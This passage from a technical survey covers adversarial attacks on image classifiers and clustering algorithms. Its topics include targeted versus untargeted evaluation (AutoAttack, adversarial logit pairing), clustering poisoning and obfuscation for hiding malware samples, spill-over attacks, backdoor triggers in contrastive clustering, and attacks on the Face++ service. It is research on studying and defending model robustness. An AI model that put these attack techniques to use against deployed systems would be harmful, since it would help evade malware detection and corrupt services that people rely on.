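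Croce and Hein used targets in FAB to save time and memory. FAB approximates the decision boundaries linearly, and its untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class y and the target t. They kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted because it is widely used and worked best against randomised defences, whose output for the same image changes from one run to the next. Barely crossing a boundary is not enough against such a defence, and the cross-entropy attack keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after crossing.

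To measure what targets add, Croce and Hein compared untargeted AutoPGD with five random restarts to targeted AutoPGD with nine targets. Both used versions of the same rescaled loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases, with a median difference of about 2.5 percentage points. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine models, consistent with Gowal and colleagues' earlier findings. The targeted attack used more computation, with nine runs to the untargeted attack's five, so the 2.5 points probably overstate the benefit of using targets.

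The largest differences occurred on defences whose robustness simpler attacks had already overestimated. One CIFAR-10 model, trained with adversarial interpolation, had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%. A single AutoPGD run with cross-entropy left it at 71.40%. Five runs with the rescaled untargeted loss reduced it to 49.40%, and nine targeted runs reduced it to 37.54%. The full AutoAttack reached 36.45%. Most of the drop came with the change of loss and the extra restarts, but switching from untargeted to targeted runs lowered accuracy by about 12 more points.

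Further targeted attempts may add little after AutoAttack's nine. An older copy of a robustness leaderboard, reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a CIFAR-10 model with 58.63% accuracy under AutoAttack. The model's designers had also run MultiTargeted, and accuracy under the two attacks combined was 58.50%, a difference of 13 images in 10,000.

### The opposite error: adversarial logit pairing

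MultiTargeted and AutoAttack try several target classes for each image and count the attack as successful if the image is misclassified as any of them. Trying only one random target per image is a much weaker test of untargeted robustness, especially when there are many classes.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) evaluated its defence on ImageNet with targeted attacks only. The defence penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version during training. The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel by up to 16/255. The attacks took at most ten steps and targeted either a random class or the least likely one. Under the strongest attack, the model still classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier result and 3.9% for the paper's own adversarially trained model without logit pairing.

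Kannan and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because of the confusion between similar dog breeds that Kurakin and colleagues had noted, and they cited earlier advice to report targeted results on ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, replied that this advice applies to attacks, not to claims about defences. Reaching a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so a defence that blocks only targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones. Evaluators who consider confusion between dog breeds harmless could merge the breeds into one class and run an untargeted attack, which would still count all other errors.

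Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released model with the same access and budget, but for up to 1,000 steps. When they chose target classes at random, the model assigned 98.6% of the attacked images to the target class and classified only 0.6% correctly. Under an untargeted attack, it classified 0.1% correctly. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code was enough to lower the accuracy substantially. Engstrom and colleagues found that the training had made the loss surface around some images bumpier, so gradient attacks took longer but still succeeded.

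The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% both come from targeted attacks, so the weak search explains the drop better than the choice of goal does. The two evaluations may also have used different networks. Kannan and colleagues describe an Inception v3 model, while Engstrom and colleagues tested a residual network. The defence's designers told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different models that had not been released. The objection to testing only targeted attacks still holds, because even a perfect search over random targets could not have supported a claim of untargeted robustness.

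The denoising network better illustrates the error of testing untargeted robustness with targeted attacks. Its designers found it more robust than the standard ResNet-152 to attacks on random targets, but this advantage vanished when Gowal and colleagues tried many targets and counted any misclassification as a success. They suggest that the denoising network has fewer reachable classes per image. An attack on a random target would then usually fail, even if about as many images as for the ResNet-152 had at least one reachable class.

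### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation so far, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. RobustBench labels its CIFAR-10 task "Untargeted, AutoAttack" because the goal is to cause any misclassification, although 18 of AutoAttack's 19 gradient-based runs target a specific class.

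Researchers often adapt the procedure to save time or add other attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four parts on 1,024 validation images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests a quarter of the CIFAR test images, which gives accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports PGD with 20 and 100 steps and a Carlini and Wagner attack alongside AutoAttack. With 1,024 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is more than twice MultiTargeted's gain over plain PGD on CIFAR-10, so small differences between papers that use different samples are weak evidence of which model is more robust.

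*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) builds an ensemble of attacks on a margin between probabilities and reports that it is faster and more effective than AutoAttack. The ensemble needs white-box access, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack for models whose gradients are useless.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarised the adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, averaged over all listed models.

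| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

For CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, for a network with an added operator called MeanSparse. But RobustBench ranks this network second, because an AutoPGD attack adapted to the operator lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The adapted attack uses a substitute gradient where the operator's own gradient would misdirect the search. The first-ranked network has the same basic design without the operator, and its accuracy is 73.71%.

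## When the clusters are recomputed after the attack

When someone reruns a clustering algorithm on data that include the attacked samples, the new cluster t may not be the group the attacker chose. The algorithm can renumber the clusters, merge the chosen one with another, split it, or move its boundary so far that most of its members are new. The one-hot vector e_t only indicates a position in the output, so the attacker needs another way to describe the target.

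Suppose samples A and B form cluster 1, while C and D form cluster 2. The attacker wants A to join C and D. On a frozen model, the attacker would aim for e_2. If the second run returns {A, C, D} as cluster 1 and {B} as cluster 2, the attack has worked, but A's output is still e_1. If the second run returns {A, B} as cluster 2 and {C, D} as cluster 1, the groups are the same as before, but A's output is e_2. The untargeted test, which accepts any number other than the original, also fails because it counts this renumbering as a success.

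A classifier that keeps learning does not have this problem. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) attacks classifiers that update themselves on the unlabelled inputs they receive. The attacker wants the updated model to give a chosen label to every input that carries a trigger pattern, and to treat other inputs much as before. The updates move the decision boundaries, but the class names stay the same, so e_t still works.

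### Naming a target by its members

The simplest solution is to pick a few typical members of the desired group and count the attack as a success if x ends up in the same cluster as most of them. This works even if the clusters are renumbered, but it can also count a merger of clusters as a success. If the second run puts A, B, C and D in a single cluster, A passes the test because it has joined C and D, even though B has joined them too. An attacker who wants to hide A in an otherwise normal clustering must also specify which samples should stay apart.

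A complete target must therefore specify, for every pair of samples, whether the two belong together. Let Y be a matrix with one row per sample, where each row is the one-hot vector of that sample's cluster. Entry (i, j) of YYᵀ is 1 if samples i and j share a cluster and 0 otherwise. Renumbering the clusters reorders the columns of Y but leaves YYᵀ unchanged. For a single sample x, the attacker can replace e_t with the vector Ye_t, which has one entry per sample and marks the original members of cluster t, the samples the attacker wants x to be clustered with.

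Biggio and colleagues measure the distance between two clusterings by comparing these matrices:

d_c(Y, Y') = ‖YYᵀ − Y'Y'ᵀ‖_F

The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With hard assignments, each pair of samples that is together in one clustering but apart in the other adds 2 to the squared distance, because the pair appears in the matrix as both (i, j) and (j, i). The renumbering from [1, 2, 3, 4] to [4, 3, 2, 1] has distance zero. With soft memberships, each entry of YYᵀ is the probability that two samples belong to the same cluster.

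When there are two clusters both before and after the attack, a pair changes status only if exactly one of its members switches cluster. If s of n samples switch, s(n − s) pairs change. For example, six switches among 100 samples change 564 pairs. The distance is the same whether the six samples move from cluster 1 to cluster 2 or the other way, so maximising d_c is an untargeted goal even with only two clusters.

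### Poisoning and obfuscation

Biggio and colleagues use d_c to define one attack of each kind. Let D be the original dataset, C its clustering before the attack, A' the attack samples and f the clustering algorithm. The two objectives are

poisoning: maximise d_c(C, f_D(D ∪ A'))

obfuscation: minimise d_c(C^t, f(D ∪ A'))

The notation f_D means that the algorithm clusters all the data, but the distance counts only the original samples. C^t is the clustering the attacker wants for all samples. It agrees with C on the original samples and puts the attack samples in whichever clusters the attacker chooses.

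Obfuscation differs from poisoning in the same way that the targeted distance loss differs from the untargeted one on a frozen model, except that C^t also describes the samples that the attacker does not want to affect. A frozen model's output for these samples cannot change, so the objective can ignore them.

The two attacks also give the attacker different powers. In poisoning, the attacker adds up to m new points anywhere within a box around the data, since these points serve only to damage the clustering. In obfuscation, the attacker starts with samples that have to keep working, such as malware, and may move each one by a Euclidean distance of at most d_max. A comparison of the two success rates would therefore reflect these different powers as well as the different goals.

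### Building bridges

Biggio and colleagues tested both attacks on single-linkage clustering, which was common in security software. The algorithm starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest. This produces a tree of mergers, and cutting the tree at some distance gives the final clusters. Because only the closest pair of members matters, a single new point between two clusters can connect them.

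In the poisoning attack, the attacker looks for such bridges. Cutting the tree into k clusters removes k − 1 links, and the attacker considers one new point on each of them. The most direct version runs the clustering once for every candidate and keeps the point that increases d_c the most. Two faster versions predict the merger without running the clustering. One uses soft memberships, so it can favour bridges between large clusters that are too far apart for a single point to connect.

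After each addition, Biggio and colleagues recomputed the clusters, using the number of clusters that brought the result closest to the original clustering. Someone running the algorithm in practice could not do this, because they would not know the original clustering, so the results show the least damage that these attack points could do. The table gives the results for the version with soft memberships, except for the final cluster count for the artificial data, which covers all the methods they tried.

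| Data | Original samples | Attack samples | Clusters before | Clusters after | Average pieces per original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two-dimensional | 80 | 20 | 4 | 7 to 14 | 3.9 |
| Malware network traffic | 475 | 25 | about 9 | 20 to 25 | 2.8 |
| MNIST digits 0, 1 and 6 | 990 | 10 | 3 | 100 | 33.9 |

The bridges mainly broke clusters up, although each is meant to merge two. On the digits, the resulting pieces hardly mixed 0s, 1s and 6s. Clusters can break up this way under single linkage because a point halfway across a gap leaves two gaps half as wide, so the algorithm has to cut the tree at a shorter distance to keep the two clusters apart. Cutting there also separates loosely connected samples within a cluster.

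Two well-placed images among the 990 digits were enough to raise the number of clusters to 100, the maximum allowed. Random images had no effect on the digits, because the algorithm put each random image in its own cluster. In high dimensions, a random point is far from all the other points, so it is unlikely to form a bridge between clusters.

According to *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Biggio and other colleagues also used bridges against Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. This attack had the opposite outcome: with 5% poisoned samples, Malheur merged its 40 clusters into one. An attacker who maximises d_c accepts either outcome, but one who wants particular malware families to merge would have to specify that in C^t.

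### Hiding 3s among 6s

For the obfuscation attack, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3 to the 990 images of 0, 1 and 6. The target clustering had three clusters, one of 3s and 6s, one of 0s and one of 1s. At the start, the 3s formed a fourth cluster, so 100 × 330 = 33,000 pairs differed from the target. Merging the 0s with the 1s would make another 108,900 pairs differ, so the objective heavily penalises such side effects.

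The attack moves each 3 straight towards the closest 6, stopping when it has used up d_max or reached that 6:

a' = a + α(d − a), with α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖)

Here a is the image of a 3 and d is the closest member of the target cluster. This rule needs no cluster number because it targets a particular sample. It is a heuristic and may not minimise the distance to C^t.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack produced almost exactly the desired clustering when d_max was between about 3 and 4, and the altered images still looked like 3s. A larger d_max gave a worse result, as the number of clusters rose to four again and some of the 3s separated from the 6s. Biggio and colleagues explain that at a moderate distance, some of the altered 3s served as bridges between the remaining 3s and the 6s, and that when these altered 3s moved closer to the 6s, the remaining 3s lost their connection.

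This heuristic can do worse with a larger budget because it moves every sample as far as the budget allows. A perfect attacker could avoid this by leaving part of the budget unused. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering only a few 3s to build bridges between clusters, but they did not test this. They tested obfuscation only on digits, so whether it works on malware is unknown.

### How one moved sample reassigns another

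Perturbing one existing sample can also change the assignments of others. For example, suppose exact k-means divides five points on a line, at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 12, into two clusters. It finds the division with the smallest total squared distance to the cluster means. The attack then moves the point at 9 to 6.5. The table gives the total for the three best divisions, where v is the point that moves.

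| Division | Total with v = 9 | Total with v = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {5, v, 12} | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| {0, 1, 5} and {v, 12} | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| {0, 1, 5, v} and {12} | 50.8 | 29.2 |

Before the attack, the clusters are {0, 1, 5} and {9, 12}. The attack moves the point at 9 to 6.5, and the recomputed clusters are {0, 1} and {5, 6.5, 12}. The moved point is still in the same cluster as 12, but the point at 5 has changed cluster even though the attack didn't move it.

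A frozen model would not have changed either assignment. The original means are 2 and 10.5, so the boundary is at 6.25, and the moved point stays on its own side. The usual k-means iteration, started from the old means, also leaves the clusters as they were. It recalculates the second mean as 9.25, which shifts the boundary to about 5.6, still to the right of 5. The iteration then stops at a division that is stable but no longer the best. Whether the perturbation succeeds therefore depends on how the defender runs the algorithm.

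Here too, moving the point further can undo the effect. The point at 5 joins 12 only if v is between about 6.34 and 7. If v moves to 6, the best division is {0, 1, 5, 6} and {12}, which puts 5 back with 0 and 1. Four pairs change whether v is 6.5 or 6, so d_c over all five points is the same. The poisoning objective counts only original samples. If only the four untouched points are counted here, three pairs change when v is 6.5 and none when it is 6.

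*Stability of Partitions Induced by Nearest-Center Assignment Under Perturbations* (2026) traces this sort of instability to points close to a boundary, where arbitrarily small perturbations can change one or many assignments. Its analysis leaves out the random starting points of ordinary k-means, which can lead to different clusters on a second run even if nobody has changed the data. Biggio and colleagues consider these starting points one reason an attacker can hardly predict the algorithm's response. Random starting points also complicate the evaluation of attacks, so a fair test would run k-means several times on clean data to see how much the clusters vary without an attack.

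For some algorithms, one can prove that a perturbation leaves the clusters unchanged. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, study convex clustering, which gives every sample its own centre and penalises differences between the centres. Samples whose centres coincide form a cluster. The solution is unique, so it does not depend on a random start. By a known theorem, the method recovers a given grouping if the weight on the penalty lies between two limits. The lower limit depends on distances within clusters and the upper one on distances between cluster means. Zheng and Li recompute these limits for the perturbed data. If the weight still lies between them, the clusters are the same as before; otherwise, they may or may not have changed.

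### Spill-over attacks

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra and colleagues try to cause such reassignments, which they call spill-over, by perturbing a single sample. The attacker has the dataset, can run the clustering on modified data, and knows approximately how it measures distance, but does not need to know which algorithm it is. The attack works on two clusters at a time:

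1. Compute the mean of the cluster that should receive the other samples.
2. Pick the sample in the other cluster that is closest to this mean.
3. Search for the perturbation of that sample that maximises d_c between the old and new clusterings, within a limit for each feature.

The search has no useful gradient, so it fits a smooth surface to the results of earlier trials and uses that surface to choose the next trial. Chhabra and colleagues choose the feature limits so that the perturbed sample does not stand out as an outlier.

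The paper compares its attack to a targeted one, but d_c doesn't distinguish which way samples move between clusters, and the paper acknowledges that they may move in the opposite direction. Only the choice of which sample to perturb, made in the first two steps, favours the chosen cluster. The score also counts the perturbed sample, so it can rise even if no other sample changes cluster.

Chhabra and colleagues give a theoretical argument for k-means in which the attacker moves a sample x from cluster 1 all the way to c_2, the mean of cluster 2. This leaves c_2 where it was, but the mean of cluster 1 shifts away from x's old position to

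c_1' = c_1 − (x − c_1)/(n_1 − 1)

where n_1 is the number of samples originally in cluster 1. Another member y of cluster 1, on the same side of c_1 as x, is now further from its own mean. If y was only slightly closer to c_1 than to c_2, it is now closer to c_2 and the old grouping cannot survive. The theorem says only that such a y may exist, because this depends on the data. The shift also becomes smaller as the cluster grows. With 200 samples in cluster 1, the mean moves by about 0.5% of the distance from c_1 to x, so y must have been very close to the boundary.

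The experiments are consistent with this. With k-means, two of 79 wheat-seed samples changed cluster in one test, and five of 209 recordings of hand postures did in another. Both counts include the perturbed sample, so one other sample spilled over in the first test and four in the second. The attack did much more damage to Ward's method, which builds a tree as single linkage does, but merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance to the cluster means. On a set of 8 by 8 pixel digits, changing one image of a 4 moved 24 of 181 images into the cluster of 1s. Ward's method never reverses a merger, so one altered image may change where a whole branch of the tree is merged.

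### An untargeted score with a targeted search

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, let the attacker perturb many samples at once. Their attack minimises

φ(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ · ‖ε‖₀ · ‖ε‖∞

Here X is the dataset, ε the perturbation and C the clustering algorithm. The function φ measures the similarity between the old and new clusterings, in this case by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which resembles NMI but corrects for agreement by chance. AMI is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The second term penalises the product of the number of altered values, ‖ε‖₀, and the largest alteration.

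This objective does not include a target, so it makes no difference whether the attacked samples join the chosen cluster, join a different one or break up into fragments, provided AMI falls by the same amount. The target is used in the search. The attacker picks a victim cluster and a target cluster, and perturbs the victim's samples that are closest to the target's mean. Each feature may change only in the direction from the victim's mean towards the target's. For example, if the target cluster is on average brighter at some pixel, the attack can only brighten that pixel. Cinà and colleagues introduced this rule to speed up the search, and they warn that it may exclude better solutions.

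The search is a genetic algorithm that starts with one random perturbation. In each round, it combines the latest perturbation with an earlier one that scored well, adds random changes and sets some entries to zero. Cinà and colleagues prove that this process finds the best perturbation with probability one if it runs forever. In their main experiments it ran for 110 rounds, so the proof is little evidence of how good those results are.

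They attacked k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering, which groups samples using a graph of their similarities. On 800 images of ankle boots and 800 of shirts, AMI fell for all three as the perturbations grew. With two clusters, a boot that leaves its cluster can only join the shirts, unless the clustering no longer separates boots from shirts. In another test, they moved images of aeroplanes and then frogs towards the cluster of automobiles. AMI fell there too, but they don't report how many of the attacked images ended up with the automobiles, which they would need to do to show that the targeted attack succeeded.

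On the boots and shirts, replacing AMI with d_c or another pairwise measure made little difference. For convex clustering, however, Zheng and Li find that a measure based on the Rand index (the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree) works as an attack objective but NMI does not. For hard clusterings, lowering the Rand index is the same as raising d_c. The choice of measure may therefore matter more for some algorithms than for others.

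Cinà and colleagues also compared their genetic attack with the spill-over attack, perturbing one sample in each case. The genetic attack could change each feature by only half as much. Each cell in the table gives the spill-over result first and the genetic attack's result second. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 on MNIST and from 0 to 16 on the smaller digits. The first four rows use Ward's method and the last two use k-means.

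| Data | Features changed | Euclidean norm | Largest change | Samples reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 2 | 413 / 151 | 873 / 552 | 147 / 73 | 2 / 12 |
| MNIST, 4 and 1 | 152 / 117 | 585 / 528 | 160 / 80 | 11 / 9.1 |
| Small digits, 9 and 8 | 54 / 12 | 15.7 / 11.5 | 9.4 / 4.7 | 21 / 21 |
| Small digits, 4 and 1 | 14 / 13 | 23.9 / 16.3 | 11.9 / 5.9 | 24 / 24 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 / 3 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 2 / 2 |
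| Hand postures | 9 / 1 | 44.4 / 5.1 | 20.0 / 5.0 | 5 / 5 |

The genetic attack matched or exceeded the spill-over attack in five of six cases, with smaller perturbations. The comparison somewhat favours the genetic attack, because only its objective penalises the number of changed features. Cinà and colleagues also used different search settings for different datasets. But the spill-over attack had an unfair advantage, because it produced pixel values outside the valid range. Clipping these values reduced the attack's count for the digits 4 and 1 from 11 to 9 on MNIST and from 24 to 21 on the smaller digits.

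In four rows the two attacks reassigned the same number of samples with quite different perturbations. This suggests that certain groups of samples switch clusters together once the clustering passes a threshold, whichever perturbation causes it. The number of reassigned samples would then reflect the structure of the data more than the strength of the attack.

### Faster attacks on HDBSCAN*

These searches rerun the whole clustering for every candidate perturbation, which is slow on large datasets. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for HDBSCAN\*, an algorithm that links samples through dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself. Its attack uses FISHDBC, a similar algorithm that can add samples to an existing clustering. The attack processes the untouched samples once, saves the result, and then adds only the perturbed samples for each candidate.

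On 4,000 MNIST images, Sonic was about 27 times as fast as attacking HDBSCAN* directly when the attacker controlled 1% of the images, and 8 to 10 times as fast with 10%. On CIFAR-10, it was 84 times as fast with 1% and 22 times as fast with 10%. Sonic's final perturbations did about as much damage to HDBSCAN* as those from the direct attack.

Sonic again optimizes only for lower similarity to the old clustering. Its search moves samples towards nearby members of the attacked clusters, which makes clusters more likely to merge. Biggio and colleagues' obfuscation step similarly moves each sample towards the closest member of the target cluster.

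HDBSCAN* also labels samples in sparse regions as noise and assigns them to no cluster. Turning a sample into noise is a success for an untargeted attacker but a failure for a targeted one. When scoring an attack, Villani and colleagues treat each noise sample as a separate cluster. Otherwise, two samples that went from the same cluster to noise would still appear to be together. Under this rule, turning a whole cluster into noise lowers AMI even though no sample has moved to another cluster.

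Villani and colleagues also tested the perturbations on other algorithms. The table shows the AMI between each algorithm's clusterings before and after the attack. The data appear to be MNIST, although the caption names a collection of newsgroup posts. The smaller attack changed 1% of the samples by up to 0.2 per feature, and the larger one changed 10% by up to 0.5.

| Algorithm under attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
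|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| DBSCAN*, a simpler density-based method | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The first three algorithms connect clusters through chains of close neighbours, so a few samples in the gap can join two clusters. The other three compare clusters as wholes, and the smaller attack barely affected them. Biggio and colleagues had suspected that algorithms based on averages would resist poisoning better than single linkage, and these results support that suspicion. Such algorithms are still vulnerable to attacks designed for them, as the spill-over results for Ward's method show.

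### Poisoning a deep clustering model during training

Deep clustering models are usually frozen in use, but an attacker who can alter their training data can influence how the clusters form. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, add a small trigger pattern to a few of the unlabelled training images. Contrastive clustering trains a model to give similar outputs for differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same image. If the trigger survives these changes, the model treats it as a stable feature of the image and learns to associate it with a cluster. After training, adding the trigger to another image can move that image towards the wrong cluster.

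The clusters do not exist when the attacker prepares the images, so the attacker cannot pick a target cluster t. The attacker can instead define a target by its members, tying the trigger to a group by choosing which images carry it. Zhou and colleagues list three aims: merging unrelated images into one cluster, shifting images with the trigger towards a target cluster, and disrupting the clusters in general. On three image datasets, the trigger made the clustering of affected images much worse, though how much worse varied between datasets. Clean images still clustered well enough to pass the usual tests.

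## Where untargeted attacks send their samples

An untargeted attacker accepts any new assignment for a sample. Where the sample ends up depends partly on the model's regions and partly on the attack, and published experiments often don't separate the two. So if samples from many different clusters all land in the same one, that doesn't necessarily mean this cluster occupies a large region of the input space or lies close to all the others.

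### Clustering breakdown

Chhabra and colleagues trained their generator against six deep clustering models on the image datasets CIFAR-10, STL-10 (also ten classes, but larger images) and CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20. Training took roughly 2,000 to 11,000 queries of 256 images each. The table shows NMI before and after the attack.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
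| CC | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.03 | 0.76 → 0.03 |
| MiCE | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| NNM | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.70 → 0.22 |
| SCAN | 0.71 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.10 | 0.67 → 0.16 |
| SPICE | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.14 |
| RUC | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.25 |

The reported accuracies use the one-to-one matching of clusters to classes that gives the highest score. SPICE's accuracy on STL-10 fell from 0.94 to 0.16, and CC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.79 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes of equal size.

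These scores don't show where the images went. NMI would be close to zero whether the attack put all images in one cluster or scattered them at random. Chhabra and colleagues therefore compared each image's class with its new cluster. They found that most images end up in a few clusters and the rest form small ones, a pattern they call "clustering breakdown". With SPICE on STL-10, most images joined the "cat" cluster. All six models showed this tendency, most strongly the weaker ones such as CC.

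CC on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case. After the attack, all the deer images were still in the deer cluster, and no images of any other class were in their own. The NMI was 0.01, which means that an image's class hardly affected which cluster it was assigned to, so nearly all the other images must have moved to the deer cluster. The other clusterings broke down less completely. With MiCE on CIFAR-10, for example, 73% of the ships and 61% of the trucks stayed in their own clusters.

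### The test on Face++

Chhabra and colleagues attacked the photo-grouping service Face++, which returns only group numbers, by training the generator on a CC model and submitting the resulting images to the service. Each album had 280 images, ten for each of 28 people. NMI fell from about 0.97 to about 0.62, averaged over ten random selections of images. The perturbations worked even though the CC model grouped clean images much less accurately than Face++, with an NMI of only 0.30.

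The remaining NMI of 0.62 overstates how well the attacked groups match the people, because NMI doesn't correct for chance. With only ten images per person, assigning the 280 images to 28 groups at random would give about 0.36.

The appendix by Chhabra and colleagues shows the new groups for 100 attacked images of ten people. Face++ put 83 of them in the groups of just two people, B12 and B18. The NMI of these 100 images alone is about 0.34, so either the other 18 people stayed much better separated or the images shown come from an unusually bad run. Since Face++ groups an album's photographs jointly, the attacked images may also have ended up together because the generator gave them a similar pattern, regardless of where the groups of B12 and B18 were before the attack.

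### Large regions or one generator?

A single generator can produce clustering breakdown even if no cluster is especially large or close. Suppose a model has ten clusters of equal size and is nearly certain of every assignment. A generator that sends every image to the same cluster changes 90% of the assignments and so achieves 90% of the highest possible distance loss. To gain the remaining 10%, it would have to recognise the images that started in that cluster and send them elsewhere. Any of the ten clusters would work equally well as the destination, so the choice could depend on the generator's random starting weights or on which pattern is easiest to learn. The distance loss also favours each sample's least likely cluster, which adds to the effect if many samples have the same least likely cluster.

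The appendix gives some evidence on this by repeating the attacks with larger budgets and listing the percentage of each class's images that stay in their own cluster. A cluster that receives most of the images normally keeps its own images too, since the perturbation pushes those towards the cluster they are already in. The table shows which class kept the most images on CIFAR-10, with budgets in the Euclidean norm.

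| Model | Budget in the main experiment | Class that kept the most | Larger budget | Class that kept the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 7.96 | deer, 100% | 10.53 | cat, 100% |
| MiCE | 5.54 | frog, 88% | 51.52 | truck, 100% |
| NNM | 15.37 | frog, 98% | 36.98 | dog, 76% |
| SCAN | 10.87 | frog, 99% | 43.45 | ship, 93% |
| SPICE | 12.04 | frog, 81% | 48.60 | horse, 56% |
| RUC | 13.28 | cat, 73% | 43.18 | dog, 96% |

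In the main experiment, the frog class kept the most images on four of the six models, although Chhabra and colleagues trained a separate generator for each. This suggests a common cause, such as a frog region that is close to many images or a frog-like texture that generators learn easily. With the larger budget, the class that kept the most images changed on all six models, and no frogs stayed in the frog cluster on any of them. The frog cluster was no harder to reach, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one did. The attack apparently sent images to a different cluster instead, which a theory based only on the size or closeness of regions does not predict.

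SPICE on STL-10 shows the same instability. In the main experiment, 99% of cats stayed in the "cat" cluster, which agrees with the main text. With the larger budget, no cats did, while 98% of aeroplanes and 62% of monkeys stayed in their own clusters. The appendix shows 20 attacked images, 19 of them in the "ship" cluster. Two of those 19 were originally ships, but in both sets of percentages no ships stayed in their own cluster. The sample images may come from another training run, or their cluster names may be wrong.

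Chhabra and colleagues could separate the explanations with a few more experiments:

- They could attack each image independently. If most images still went to one cluster, a shared generator could not be the reason. Their SPSA runs did attack images separately, but they report only the scores and not the destinations.
- They could train several generators with the same budget and different random starting weights. If the destination changed each time, it would not be a property of the model.
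- They could train one targeted generator for each cluster. If the generator aimed at horses moved as many images as the one that sent them to cats, the "cat" cluster would not be special.

A destination that stayed the same in all these tests can still have a small region. Consider a frozen k-means model on a line, with centroids at 0, 4 and 10. Cluster 1 covers everything below 2, cluster 2 runs from 2 to 7, and cluster 3 covers everything above 7. Cluster 1 has samples at −1, 0 and 1, cluster 2 at 3, 4 and 5, and cluster 3 at 8, 10 and 12. If every sample takes the shortest way out of its cluster, all six samples from clusters 1 and 3 land in cluster 2, because it lies between the other two. Yet cluster 2 has the smallest region, since the other two extend without limit.

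### Dominant labels

Researchers had seen a similar concentration in classifiers some years earlier. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that changes the assignment of most images it is added to. Their method goes through a set of images, and when the current perturbation doesn't change an image's assignment, it adds the smallest extra step that does, then shrinks the result to fit the budget. The method never specifies which class an image should reach.

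Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. Across six networks, perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 changed the assigned class of 77.8% to 93.7% of images. For GoogLeNet, they drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j whenever most images of class i moved to j. The graph had several disconnected parts, and within each part most arrows pointed to the same class, which they call a dominant label. They suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, but they did not test this.

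Another of their experiments suggests a different reason why one perturbation works on so many images. For each image, they computed the smallest untargeted perturbation, which points toward the nearest boundary. These directions had much in common across images. On CaffeNet, a random perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changed about 10% of assignments, while one drawn at random from the 100 most common boundary directions changed nearly 38%. The universal perturbation changed 85%. Many images can therefore cross a boundary in the same direction, whatever the size of the region on the other side.

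*FG-UAP* (2022) reports that, on every network it tested, its universal perturbations most often moved images to the class that the network assigned to the perturbation alone. This suggests that the perturbation works like a faint picture of that class, which outweighs the original image. The same check could help explain clustering breakdown. If SPICE assigned the generator's average perturbation to the "cat" cluster, the pattern in the perturbation would be a likelier cause than the size of the cluster's region.

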